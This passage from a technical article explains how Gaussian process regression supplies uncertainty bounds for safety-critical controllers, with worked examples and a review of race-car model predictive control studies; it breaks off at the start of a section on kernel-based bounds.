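# Uncertainty bounds for Gaussian process models in safety-critical control

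## What a Gaussian process predicts and what a controller needs from it

Gaussian process (GP) regression estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements. For any input it returns a prediction and a standard deviation, which grows as the input moves away from the data. Control engineers use GP regression to correct the physical models inside controllers for cars, drones and robot arms. Usually, a nominal model comes from physics and a GP estimates the residual, the part of the machine's behavior that the nominal model leaves out. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) reviews this approach at length.

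The *Regression* chapter of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) gives a typical example, in which the task was to predict the torque at one joint of a seven-joint robot arm from the 21 positions, velocities and accelerations of its joints. The arm is hydraulic and light enough to flex, which breaks the assumptions of rigid-body mechanics. Over 4,449 test cases, the rigid-body model had a squared error of 0.104 and the GP had 0.011, on a scale where always guessing the average torque scores about 1. The rigid-body parameters were fitted to a much larger data set, and the gap would probably have been smaller if they had been fitted to the same training data as the GP.

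An average error that small is enough to choose a good torque most of the time. But a safety guarantee needs a limit on the error at the one posture where the arm is next to a person, and the average doesn't provide one. Whether an engineer can use the GP's standard deviation to set that limit depends on the assumptions behind its calculation.

### From a kernel to a prediction

A GP is a probability distribution over functions. Formally it is a collection of random variables, one for the function value f(x) at each input x, such that any finite number of them have a joint Gaussian distribution. Two ingredients determine it. The mean function gives the expected value at each input, and engineers often set it to zero when a nominal model has already taken out the main trend. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). Nearly all the modelling judgement goes into the kernel,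 which Rasmussen and Williams describe as the place where the assumptions about the function enter. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here s² is the signal variance, the typical squared size of the function, and ℓ is the length-scale, roughly how far the input must move before the function can change much. Function values are nearly equal at inputs much closer together than ℓ and almost independent at inputs several length-scales apart. A kernel must produce a positive semidefinite covariance matrix for any choice of inputs, which means that no weighted sum of function values may have a negative variance.

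Functions from a squared-exponential GP are infinitely differentiable, which is a strong assumption for a machine with friction or contact. The Matérn kernels have an extra parameter that controls smoothness. The squared-exponential kernel is the limit of this family as smoothness goes to infinity (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025, *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*). The exponential kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), also belongs to the family and gives much rougher functions.

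The data are n measurements yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where the noise terms εᵢ are independent and Gaussian with variance σₙ². The measurements and the value f(x) at a new input then have a joint Gaussian distribution, and the ordinary rule for conditioning one Gaussian variable on others gives the answer in closed form:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

K is the n × n matrix of covariances between the training inputs, k(x) is the vector of covariances between x and each training input, y is the vector of measurements, and I is the identity matrix. The posterior mean μ(x) is a weighted sum of the measurements. The posterior variance σ²(x) is the prior variance k(x, x) minus the part that the data explain. The computation needed to solve the linear system grows with the cube of n, so the robot-arm result above came from an approximation built on 4,096 of the 44,484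 training cases.

With a single measurement the matrices shrink to numbers and the whole calculation fits on a line. Take s² = 1, a noise variance of 0.01, and one observation y = 1 at x = 0. For length-scale 1, the covariance between inputs 0 and 1 is exp(−1/2) = 0.607. The mean at x = 1 is therefore 0.607/1.01 = 0.60, and the variance is 1 − 0.607²/1.01 = 0.636, a standard deviation of 0.80. Other kernels give other answers from the same observation:

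| Kernel | k(0, 1) | Mean at x = 1 | Standard deviation | Mean ± 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 1 | 0.607 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.99 to 2.20 |
| Squared-exponential, ℓ = 3 | 0.946 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.26 to 1.61 |
| Exponential, ℓ = 1 | 0.368 | 0.36 | 0.93 | −1.50 to 2.23 |

Tripling the length-scale cuts the interval to less than half its width, and no new data went in.

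The formula for σ²(x) also omits y, so with the hyperparameters (s², ℓ and σₙ²) fixed, the posterior standard deviation depends on the measurement locations but not on the measured values. Suppose the measurement at x = 0 had been 5 instead of 1. Before seeing any data, the model's prediction for that measurement has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so a reading of 5 is strong evidence that something in the model is wrong. Yet the mean at x = 1 moves from 0.60 to 3.00 while the standard deviation stays at 0.80. The standard deviation would keep shrinking as data came in even if every new point contradicted the model. Surprising data can widen the interval only by changing the hyperparameters.

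### Choosing the hyperparameters

The standard way to set them is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model gives to the measurements after averaging over all functions:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + σₙ²I) − (n/2) log 2π

In *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, Rasmussen (2022) interprets the first term as measuring data fit and the second as penalizing complexity, and calls the result an automatic Occam's razor. A flexible model can fit many different data sets, so it assigns less probability to each.

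In the one-observation example, K + σₙ² equals 1.01 whatever ℓ is, so the marginal likelihood is the same for ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 3, even though they give standard deviations of 0.80 and 0.34. If a second measurement at x = 1 gives −1, the likelihood at ℓ = 1 is more than 200,000 times the likelihood at ℓ = 3, because a function with length-scale 3 is very unlikely to fall from 1 to −1 over that distance. If the second measurement gives 1 instead, the likelihood is higher at ℓ = 3, but only by a factor of about 2.5. So a single contradictory measurement can rule out a smooth model, but a few consistent measurements are only weak evidence for it. This asymmetry is awkward for safety because the smooth model also has the narrower interval.

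With more data the criterion can work well. In *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a GP with ℓ = 1, s = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the same settings as in the hand example. They then fixed the length-scale at each of two wrong values and optimised the other two hyperparameters. At ℓ = 0.3 the fitted noise standard deviation dropped to 0.00005, and the model fitted a difference between two neighbouring points as a sharp swing in the function. At ℓ = 3 the noise standard deviation rose to 0.89, and the model fitted most of the variation as noise. Both fits are coherent explanations of the same points, but the marginal likelihood was clearly higher at the true settings.

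Scampicchio and colleagues note that optimising the hyperparameters is a non-convex problem, so a gradient-based search can stop at a local optimum that depends on the starting point. They mention sampling over the hyperparameters as an alternative. After optimisation, the formulas for μ and σ treat the optimised values as if they were known in advance, and an error in those values can leave the interval too narrow with no warning.

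### What robust control requires

Robust control is the design of a controller that works for every model in a given set. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) describes how to combine it with a learned model. The engineer first learns a model of the system from data, then uses it to derive an uncertainty set, a set of possible systems that contains the true one with a stated high probability. A robust method then produces a controller that works for every system in the set, and so works for the true system with at least the stated probability. The uncertainty set is all that this approach requires from the GP, but it must be explicit, given as numbers a program can compute, so a bound with an unknown constant is not enough.

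Control performance typically worsens as the uncertainty set grows, and Fiedler and colleagues note that if the set is too large, the control goal may be unachievable.

The one-observation example shows how this happens. Suppose the next state of a system is f(x) + u, where u is the control input, and the next state must lie between −1 and 1. The system is at x = 1, and the engineer takes the mean plus or minus two standard deviations as the uncertainty set for f(1). With ℓ = 3, the set runs from 0.26 to 1.61, and any input u between −1.26 and −0.61 keeps the next state within limits for every value in the set. With ℓ = 1, the set is 3.19 wide, which is more than the permitted range of 2, so no input can keep the next state within limits for every value. No feasible controller exists, even if the true f(1) is harmless.

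ℓ = 3 is not necessarily the better choice, because its set can certify an unsafe input. Suppose the true value of f(1) is −0.5, which lies in the set for ℓ = 1 but outside the set for ℓ = 3. A controller that relies on the set for ℓ = 3 and applies the input in the middle of its feasible range, −0.94, sends the system to −1.44, well outside the limit. The set must be small enough to let the machine move, but large enough that the controller does not certify an unsafe action as safe.

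Most of the bounds in this field have the form μ(x) ± βσ(x), where the scaling factor β sets the interval's half-width in standard deviations. In the example, a feasible input exists for β up to 1.25 with length-scale ℓ = 1, and up to 2.96 with ℓ = 3. The values of β required by rigorous theorems can be far larger, and control engineers have often replaced them with an ad hoc constant, which voids the guarantee. Collecting more data can solve the problem while keeping the guarantee. One measurement at x = 1 would bring the standard deviation there below 0.1 under either length-scale, but taking it requires driving the system to x = 1.

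Many controllers in this field use model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a plan over a short horizon and applies only the first input of each plan. Scampicchio and colleagues distinguish robust from stochastic MPC. Robust MPC assumes that disturbances have a hard upper limit and plans for the worst case, which can make it overly cautious. Stochastic MPC allows disturbances with no upper limit, such as Gaussian noise, and requires constraints to hold with a chosen probability. GP models fit stochastic MPC more naturally, but a high-probability uncertainty set lets engineers use them with robust methods too, provided it is clear what the probability refers to.

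### What "95 per cent" refers to

In the Bayesian sense, the function value lies within two standard deviations of a GP's mean with about 95 per cent probability. The function is a random draw from the GP, and the 95 per cent is an average over all the functions the GP might have produced. In the frequentist sense, the function is fixed but unknown, like the dynamics of a particular robot arm, and only the noise is random. An interval then has 95 per cent coverage if it contains the true value in 95 per cent of repeated experiments on the same function, each with fresh noise.

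The Bayesian and frequentist readings of a 95 per cent interval can give very different numbers. For a fixed function with f(0) = 1 and f(1) = −0.5, we can repeatedly measure the function at x = 0 and compute the interval at x = 1. With ℓ = 3, the interval reaches down to −0.5 only when the measurement noise falls below −0.81, which is eight noise standard deviations below zero, so the frequentist coverage at x = 1 is practically zero. With ℓ = 1, the interval contains −0.5 in practically every repetition. Both figures are far from 95 per cent, but they don't contradict the Bayesian claim, which is about an average over functions drawn from the model. Under the ℓ = 3 model, a function with these two values is more than four standard deviations from what is expected, so such functions hardly affect that average.

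Fiedler and colleagues argue that safety calls for the frequentist reading, because a robust controller has to work on one particular system, and that system is not a random draw. In *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) take the Bayesian reading and assume that the unknown function is a sample from the GP. They do so because the frequentist bounds of the time depended on constants that engineers could rarely calculate, so people guessed them. A guarantee for a fixed function is stronger, but it is only as reliable as the constants it uses. The literature does not always distinguish the two readings. Scampicchio and colleagues write a general form for bounds from research on bandit problems, where an algorithm learns by trial which option gives the highest reward, and attach the posterior GP's probability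 to it. Fiedler and colleagues, discussing bounds from the same line of research, stress that the probability concerns the noise alone.

The shaded band in a typical GP plot is pointwise, meaning that it contains the function with 95 per cent probability at each input considered separately. If the errors at a hundred inputs were independent, the probability that the band contained the function at all of them would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Errors at neighbouring inputs are correlated, so the true probability is higher, but it can still be far below 95 per cent. A controller needs a band that contains the function at all inputs at once, because its trajectory passes through many states. An optimiser also chooses those states partly because the predictions there look favourable, so it tends to pick states where the predictions are too favourable.

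Lederer and colleagues give the definition that control papers rely on. A probabilistic uniform error bound is a function η(x) such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, |μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ η(x) for all x in the region of interest simultaneously. For a finite list of inputs, one can get a crude bound by dividing δ among them. Dividing δ = 0.05 among a hundred inputs leaves 0.0005 for each, which in the Bayesian setting raises the scaling factor from about 2 to about 3.5. Real state spaces are continuous, so a proof must also bound how much the function can vary between the listed points. A uniform bound can use either Bayesian or frequentist probability, and the one that Lederer and colleagues prove is Bayesian.

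The interval formula above is for the function f. A new measurement also contains noise, so its interval uses the variance σ²(x) + σₙ². This makes little difference far from the data, where the standard deviation rises only from 0.338 to 0.352 at x = 1 with ℓ = 3. The difference is much larger near the data. After a hundred measurements at x = 0, the standard deviation is about 0.01 for f(0) but still about 0.1 for the next measurement. Only about 16 per cent of new measurements there will fall within the two-standard-deviation interval for f, even though that interval is correct. Which interval a controller should use depends on the source of the noise. If the noise comes from the sensor, the machine itself follows f, and the controller should use the interval for f. If the noise is a real disturbance such as wind, it moves the machine, and the uncertainty set has to include it.

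### Functions that a kernel can build

A frequentist bound cannot hold for every function, since an arbitrary function could take any value between two measurements. The bound therefore needs an assumption that restricts how f can vary. The usual one is that f belongs to the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel and that its norm in that space is below some limit.

Kanagawa and colleagues build this space step by step. Fix one argument of the kernel at a point xᵢ and what remains, k(·, xᵢ), is a function of the other argument. For the squared-exponential kernel it is a bump centred on xᵢ. Add up finitely many such bumps with positive or negative weights, f = Σ cᵢ k(·, xᵢ), and define the squared norm of the sum as

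‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The RKHS consists of all such sums together with the limits of sequences of them that converge in this norm. The space has a special property: the inner product of f with the bump k(·, x) equals f(x). From the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it follows at once that

|f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ √k(x, x)

If the signal variance is 1, then √k(x, x) = 1, and a function with norm 2 stays between −2 and 2.

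The norm also measures roughness. For Matérn kernels, its square is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the sum of the squared sizes of the function and its derivatives up to a certain order, so a small function that wiggles quickly can have a large norm. In the earlier example with f(0) = 1 and f(1) = −0.5, the smallest norm of any function through both points is 1.71 with ℓ = 1 and 4.57 with ℓ = 3. An RKHS norm bound B is therefore meaningful only for a specified kernel and hyperparameters.

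Kanagawa and colleagues show that, when the measurements have no noise, the GP's standard deviation σ(x) is exactly the largest error that the posterior mean can make at x over all functions of norm 1. For a function with norm at most B, the error is then at most Bσ(x). B therefore replaces the scaling factor, and the bound involves no probability and does not assume that the function is random. The standard deviation thus has a worst-case meaning as well as a Bayesian one, and frequentist bounds for GPs build on the worst-case meaning. When the data are noisy, the bound has a further term and holds with probability 1 − δ.

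The two assumptions, that f is a sample from the GP and that f has a finite norm in the RKHS of the same kernel, exclude each other whenever the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels. A sample from the GP then lies outside the RKHS with probability one. Such a sample is an infinite sum of basis functions of the RKHS, each with an independent standard Gaussian weight. The squared norm of the first m terms is the sum of m squared weights, so its average is m, which grows without limit as terms are added. Kanagawa and colleagues warn that this argument is a heuristic, because the sum converges in a weaker sense than the norm requires. The proof uses Driscoll's zero–one law, by which a GP sample belongs to a given RKHS with probability either zero or one.

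How much the difference matters is debatable. For Matérn kernels, functions in the RKHS are smoother than GP samples by d/2 orders of differentiation, where d is the number of inputs. For the robot arm, which has 21 inputs, that would be more than ten orders. Lederer and colleagues cite this kind of mismatch as a reason to avoid the RKHS, which they describe as usually small compared with the range of functions the GP prior supports. For the squared-exponential kernel, they contrast the analytic functions in its RKHS with the space of all continuous functions. That contrast overstates the gap, because the samples can approximate continuous functions but are themselves infinitely differentiable with probability one. Kanagawa and colleagues show that these samples lie in spaces only slightly larger than the RKHS and have properties very similar to those of RKHS functions. They also show that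 the posterior mean converges to the true function at the same optimal rate in both the Bayesian and the RKHS analysis.

That reassurance applies to the prediction, but not to an interval whose width depends on B. An engineer who fits the length-scale by marginal likelihood assumes that the function is a sample from the GP. If the same engineer then applies a norm-based bound, they also assume that the function's norm is at most some finite B. The two assumptions conflict because no finite B bounds the norm of a function sampled from the GP.

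## Race cars that take their safety margin from posterior variance

A controller can also take its safety margin directly from the posterior variance, without a uniform error bound, by treating the GP's probabilities as correct. Researchers at ETH Zurich first built a racing controller this way for a simulated race in *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars* (2017). They later moved on to remote-controlled miniature cars and a full-size driverless race car. Racing is a demanding test because the fastest line runs close to the edge of the track, so the margin must be small enough to keep the car fast but large enough to prevent a collision.

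### The part of the car that the GP learns

*Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger, 2017) uses a bicycle model as its nominal model, merging the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. The state is the car's two position coordinates, heading, forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate (how fast the heading turns). The inputs are the steering angle and the motor's duty cycle, which works like a throttle. The model computes tyre forces with a standard formula that is only approximate, and small errors in it matter a great deal near the limit of grip.

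The researchers compared the measured state with the nominal model's prediction from one step earlier every 20 milliseconds. They trained a separate GP on the differences in each of the three velocities. Position and heading needed no GP because they follow from the velocities by geometry.

The GPs take the three velocities, the duty cycle and the steering angle as inputs. Hewing and colleagues left out the car's position, reasoning that the model's errors don't depend on where the car is. This greatly reduces the data needed, since data from one corner also applies to every similar corner. They trained the GPs on 325 data points and set the hyperparameters by maximum likelihood.

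Even 325 points were too many to process in full within 20 milliseconds, so the controller used a sparse approximation, which summarises the data through a few artificial inputs called inducing inputs. It placed ten of them along the trajectory it had planned one step earlier. The approximation is good only near that trajectory, but the next plan usually lies close to it.

### From posterior variance to a narrower track

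Each plan covers 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. The first step starts from a measured state, so the GP's formulas apply directly. From the second step on, the starting state is itself uncertain, and a GP evaluated at a random input no longer gives a Gaussian prediction. Hewing and colleagues approximated it as Gaussian anyway, accepting a cheap method "at the cost of strict guarantees". They linearised the model around the predicted mean, which gives two update rules:

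μᵢ₊₁ = f(μᵢ, uᵢ) + B g(μᵢ, uᵢ)

Σᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ Σᵢ Aᵢᵀ + B (Σg(μᵢ, uᵢ) + Σw) Bᵀ

Here μᵢ and Σᵢ are the mean and covariance of the state i steps ahead, uᵢ is the planned input, f is the nominal model and g is the GP's posterior mean. The matrix B adds the GP's outputs to the velocities but not to the position or heading. Aᵢ contains the derivatives of the corrected model with respect to the state. The term Aᵢ Σᵢ Aᵢᵀ carries existing uncertainty forward, so an uncertain heading leads to an uncertain position a few steps later. The other term adds the GP's posterior variance Σg at the predicted point and the noise variance Σw, because the model treats the noise as a disturbance that moves the car.

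Scampicchio and colleagues compare linearisation with two other ways to propagate a Gaussian through a GP. Exact moment matching computes the true mean and variance of the next state, and the other method tracks a few representative points. All three return a single Gaussian, so none can represent a prediction with two peaks. Linearisation can also overestimate or underestimate the variance, but it is popular because it takes little computation.

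The controller then needs a rule that turns Σᵢ into a margin. A chance constraint requires the car to be on the track with at least a chosen probability at each predicted step. For a track of half-width r, Hewing and colleagues replaced this requirement with a limit on the predicted mean, which must stay within a smaller distance of the centreline:

r̃ᵢ = r − β √λᵢ

λᵢ is the variance of the car's position in its most uncertain direction, and the scaling factor β depends on the chosen probability. This is constraint tightening. On a track with a half-width of 20 centimetres and a position standard deviation of 3 centimetres, β = 1 leaves the mean 17 centimetres on either side of the centreline. To keep the car within the margin with 95 per cent probability in two dimensions, β has to be 2.45, which leaves 12.7 centimetres. At that setting, a standard deviation above 8.2 centimetres would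 leave no track at all.

For the race cars, the researchers set β = 1. The formal guarantee is therefore only 39 per cent, the probability that a two-dimensional Gaussian variable lies within its one-standard-deviation ellipse. The actual chance of staying on the track is higher, because an error toward the centreline does no harm. If the mean is at the tightened limit and the track edge is nearly straight, the chance is about 84 per cent at that step. To make the controller less cautious, they also tightened the limit for only the first 20 of the 30 steps.

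The controller also saved computing time by calculating the variances from its previous plan and holding them fixed while it optimised the new one. The margin therefore still depended on uncertainty, but the optimiser did not account for how a slower or more familiar manoeuvre would reduce that uncertainty.

Hewing and colleagues used a wider margin in the same paper's simulation of an underwater vehicle, where computing time was less tight. They set β = 2 for the limits on pitch angle, which allows a 2.28 per cent chance of breaking each limit. The controller started with no data about the water's nonlinear friction and planned a visible margin on its first large manoeuvre. A linear controller without a GP broke the pitch limit in both tested changes of angle.

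### Lap times on the miniature and full-size cars

Hewing and colleagues drove 20 laps with the nominal controller, trained the GP on the data, and drove 20 more.

| | Nominal controller | GP controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap time | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average one-step model error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Average computing time | 18.2 ms | 17.2 ms |
| Plans finished within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

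The nominal controller drove erratically and had several small collisions with the track boundary. It reached higher top speeds than the GP controller, but this often caused problems when it braked for a slow corner. The GP controller drove much more consistent lines, and the paper reports that it had fewer collisions but gives no count for either controller. The GP controller also finished its plans on time more often, even though its model was more complex, because the nominal controller repeatedly had to make large changes to its plan.

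In 2019 Kabzan, Hewing, Alexander Liniger and Zeilinger applied the method to a full-size driverless race car in *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Racing*. Their controller kept a set of 300 data points and replaced points in it with more informative ones as the car drove. Lap times fell by 10 per cent.

### Errors that repeat at every step

The variance update adds Σg at each step, as if the residual were drawn independently every 20 milliseconds. But all the errors come from one fixed function, so if the model overestimates the grip in a corner, it will probably do so at every step through that corner.

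The simplest example is a system x⁺ = x + g, where g is an unknown constant with mean zero and standard deviation s. After 25 steps the state has moved by 25g, so its standard deviation is 25s. Under the independence assumption the variances add up to 25s², which gives a standard deviation of only 5s. An interval of two standard deviations then extends 10s to either side and contains the true state only if |g| < 0.4s, which happens 31 per cent of the time instead of 95.

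Partial correlation also matters if it is positive. If the errors at any two steps have correlation ρ, the variance after 25 steps is s²(25 + 600ρ). A correlation of 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 18s, and even 0.1 gives 9.2s, nearly twice the 5s for independent errors.

In the race cars, the GP corrects velocities, and velocity errors add up to position errors. If the velocity error grows by the same unknown amount at every step, the true standard deviation of the position over the 20 tightened steps is 3.8 times what the independence assumption gives. A margin of one calculated standard deviation is therefore only about a quarter of the true standard deviation, and the chance of staying on the track falls from 84 per cent to about 60 per cent. This is close to a worst case for errors that have the same size at each step, because a real residual changes with the car's speed and steering.

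Two years after the racing paper, some of the same researchers analysed the problem in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Hewing, Arcari and colleagues, 2019). They compared two GPs with the same mean, 0.95x, and the same variance at every input. One had a length-scale of 10 and the other 0.1. The step-by-step update predicts the same spread for both, but in 20,000 simulated trajectories the long length-scale gave a much wider spread. The spread does not grow forever, because the factor 0.95 pulls the state back toward zero. Leaving out the noise, a constant offset with standard deviation s leads to a final standard deviation of 20s, whereas assuming independent errors at each step gives 3.2s.

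So a length-scale that is too long causes two problems. It makes the posterior variance too small at each step, and it implies a strong correlation between steps, which the update ignores.

Smaller time steps make the problem worse. In *The Past Does Matter*, Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022) worked through a system with a constant unknown force and a linear pull toward equilibrium. The true variance settles at a fixed value, but the step-by-step calculation settles at that value multiplied by ah/(2 − ah), where a is the strength of the pull and h is the time step. With a = 1 and h = 0.1, the calculated standard deviation is 23 per cent of the true one. With h = 0.01 it is 7 per cent. Shorter steps put more errors into the same period, and because the calculation treats them as independent, more of them cancel.

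Ridderbusch and colleagues trace the mistake to a missing covariance between the state and the next error. The two are correlated because, after one step, the state already depends on the unknown function. When they included that covariance, the calculated variance matched the exact solution.

The 2019 paper by Hewing and colleagues offers three remedies that work for more general GPs. The first keeps the linearisation but calculates the covariance between the GP's errors at all pairs of steps, so the computation grows with the square of the horizon instead of linearly. It was almost exact for the constant offset but made significant errors when the unknown quantity was a gain that multiplies the state. The second samples whole trajectories, treating each sampled value as a data point for the following steps. Sampling is its only approximation, but the computation grows with the cube of the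 horizon. The third draws approximate samples of the unknown function, each a sum of a limited number of basis functions with random weights, and simulates the system with each sample. Its computation grows linearly with the horizon, and in the paper's simple examples ten or fewer basis functions gave almost the same results as sampling whole trajectories. Both sampling methods can still be too slow for a controller.

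The independence assumption can also make the margin too large, because errors can be negatively correlated once the GP has data. With the squared-exponential kernel, a length-scale of 1 and one measurement at x = 0, the errors at −1 and 1 have a correlation of −0.36. Negatively correlated errors cancel, so the step-by-step update overstates the spread.

Replanning also protects the cars because the controller measures the state and plans again every 20 milliseconds, so error never builds up unnoticed over 25 steps. The later steps of the plan still matter because they determine when the car starts to brake. If the safety margin at those steps is too small, the car can reach a corner in a state where no input can keep it on the track.

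### GP controllers since 2024

Controllers still use the variance margin, now with much better software. *L4acados* (Lahr, Näf and colleagues, 2024) connects standard machine-learning libraries to a fast MPC solver, and was run on a 1:24-scale race car and a full-size test vehicle. It propagates variance with essentially the same formula as in 2017, so the independence assumption remains. The solver can now recalculate the margins between iterations, whereas older controllers took them from the previous plan, but it still leaves out how the planned inputs affect the size of the margin. Lahr and colleagues point out that the car slows down under uncertainty only because the narrower track forces it toward the centreline.

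Their simulations separate the effect of the margin from that of the learned correction. The controller had a nominal model that wrongly assumed rear-wheel drive and overestimated the grip, and it drove for 3,000 steps, or 100 seconds.

| Model in the controller | Laps completed | Left the track | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 20.3 | No | 5.9 ms |
| Nominal model | 20.4 | Yes | 6.0 ms |
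| Nominal model and GP with no data | 15.7 | No | 6.6 ms |
| Nominal model and GP with 400 points | 19.4 | No | 11.9 ms |
| Nominal model and GP with 100 points, updated while driving | 17.2 | No | 16.5 ms |

A GP with no data predicts a residual of zero, so it adds a safety margin without correcting the model. That margin kept the car on the track despite a bad model, but the car covered 23 per cent less distance. With 400 data points, the controller recovered most of that distance and still kept the car on the track. In addition to the margin from posterior variance, the controller kept a fixed safety distance from the track boundary to cover delays, incomplete optimisation and other unmodelled effects.

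Lahr and colleagues ran a double lane change at 30 kilometres per hour in the full-size vehicle. The nominal controller tracked the path poorly and steered aggressively. They fitted a GP to 136 points from that drive and repeated the manoeuvre with a safety margin set for 95 per cent probability, which gave better tracking and smoother steering. Each plan took 8.2 milliseconds to compute on a laptop, within the 20 milliseconds available. The GP's data came from the same manoeuvre at the same speed, so this was the easiest test of its variance.

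Other recent controllers use the GP without any margin. In *MAP2*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) raced a 1:10-scale car whose controller plans with a simple geometric model and looks up the steering angle in a table calculated from a tyre model. A sparse GP with 200 inducing inputs predicts a correction to that angle. The controller adds the posterior mean and does not use the posterior variance. The limits on the car's distance from the centreline are soft, so a plan may exceed them but incurs a penalty.

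Huang and colleagues found a safe speed by experiment, starting at half of the ideal speed profile and raising it until the car crashed. On one of two tracks, at 75 per cent of the profile, the car with the GP correction averaged 10.6 centimetres from the planned line instead of 14.3, and 6.76 seconds per lap instead of 6.83. At 50 per cent on the other track, the correction slightly increased the average distance. The whole control cycle took about 9 milliseconds.

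*Learning-based model predictive control with moving horizon state estimation for autonomous racing* (2025) combines GP regression with a method for estimating the vehicle's state. It reports strong results on two race tracks but leaves testing on a real car to future work.

Computing time is no longer a reason to leave out the variance margin, at least with a few hundred data points. Huang and colleagues wanted better tracking with little computation, and the mean is enough for that. Lahr and colleagues wanted a controller that stays safe while its model is still poor, so they also needed the variance.

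### What a completed lap measures

A completed lap is evidence about the nominal model, the GP, the solver, the margin, the fixed safety distance and the constant replanning together, so it does not measure the coverage of the GP's intervals. Progress around the track doesn't measure safety either, because in simulation the nominal controller completed as many laps as the one using the exact model but left the track.

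Counting collisions would be more informative, but the number of laps is small. If laps are treated as independent, even 20 without contact would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision risk of up to 14 per cent per lap. A controller whose intervals are much too narrow can also avoid collisions if replanning corrects the errors in time. Collisions can still happen when the intervals are correct, since β = 1 accepts a substantial chance of violation at each step.

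The racing data could have supported a direct test. At 9.61 seconds per lap and 20 milliseconds per step, 20 laps contain about 9,600 one-step predictions. Hewing and colleagues plotted the first lap's yaw-rate errors against the GP's two-standard-deviation interval and judged that the two matched well. This is useful evidence about single steps, though they gave no coverage figure. The independence assumption introduces no error over one step, so testing it would mean comparing the position predicted 10 or 20 steps ahead with the position the car reached. The comparison must use the inputs actually applied, because the controller replaces each plan long before the car has carried it out.

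The miniature-car experiment also changed two things at once, since the GP controller had both a better model and a safety margin. Huang and colleagues' results show that the learned mean can improve lap times by itself, so the 7 per cent reduction in average lap time on the miniature cars is not evidence that the posterior variance was correct.

### When the tyres or the road change

The residual changes as tyres wear and warm up and as roads get wet, but the GP formulas assume that it stays the same. The posterior standard deviation depends on neither the age of the measurements nor their values. In the earlier example, a hundred measurements at one input leave a posterior standard deviation of about 0.01 there. If new tyres then shift the residual by 0.3, the true value lies about 30 standard deviations from the mean. Ten measurements on the new tyres move the mean by only 9 per cent of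 the shift, while shrinking the standard deviation further.

One answer is to discard old data. Lahr and colleagues' online version adds a point at every step and, once it holds 100, removes an old one at random. If every point is equally likely to be removed, half of the old data is gone after 69 steps, or 2.3 seconds. A simulated lap took about 174 steps, so when the car returned to a corner, only about 17 per cent of the points from its last visit would remain. Discarding data quickly lets the model adapt to a change in grip, but it also widens the intervals in places where the car has already collected data.

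Scampicchio and colleagues describe many other rules for choosing which points to keep. Most keep the most informative points, and some also give less weight to old data. A rule that judges a point by its location and ignores its age can keep a measurement from worn-out tyres indefinitely. Recalibrating from recent errors is another option, which belongs with conformal methods.

Huang and colleagues kept the steering table made for one set of tyres, fitted their car with another set, and retrained the GP on data from the new tyres. At 75 per cent of the speed profile, the car finished its ten laps, but it hit the wall under an older controller with the same table and no GP. The result shows that a retrained GP can correct an outdated physical model. It does not show how the car would drive just after a tyre change, when the GP is outdated too. Huang and colleagues leave updating the GP during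 the drive to future work.

None of these GPs takes the car's position as an input, so they cannot represent a road surface that varies around the track. If the car takes a wet corner and a dry corner with the same speeds and steering, the GP averages the two residuals and treats the difference as noise. It therefore overestimates the grip in the wet corner on every lap. Adding position as an input would fix this, but the GP would then need data from every part of the track.

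### Opponents and obstacles

In driving, the unknown function can also be another driver's behaviour. In *A Gaussian Process Model for Opponent Prediction in Autonomous Racing*, Zhu, Busch and colleagues (2022) trained a GP on earlier races to predict how an opponent responds to the car behind it. They sampled future trajectories from the GP and gave the resulting uncertainty to an MPC controller, which used it to decide how closely to overtake. On 1:10-scale cars at about 2.8 metres per second, this controller clearly outperformed one that predicted the opponent with a standard MPC model.

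Robots also use GPs to represent the distance to obstacles. In *Distance-Certified Safe Control in Unknown Environments via Spatio-Temporal Composition of Gaussian Processes*, Zarabini, Di Gregorio and Notarstefano (2026) start from a sensor scan, which gives a set of points on the surfaces of nearby objects. They assign a negative value to each point and use a positive prior mean, so the posterior mean is negative near obstacles and positive far from them. The robot must stay where the posterior mean is positive.

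Zarabini and colleagues calculate the length-scale from the required distance, the number of scan points, the largest gap in the scan and the speed of the obstacles, rather than fitting it to data. They prove that the robot then keeps the required distance as long as the controller can always find a suitable input. Their guarantee relies on known limits for the gaps in the scan and the obstacles' speed, not on the posterior variance, and they have tested it only in simulation.

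## Kernel-based bounds tested on a mass-spring-damper system

The racing controllers use a scaling factor β chosen by their designers. In a frequentist bound, β is instead calculated from the data, the size of the noise and an assumption about the unknown function. Most such bounds derive from research on bandit problems.

### How the scaling factor shrank

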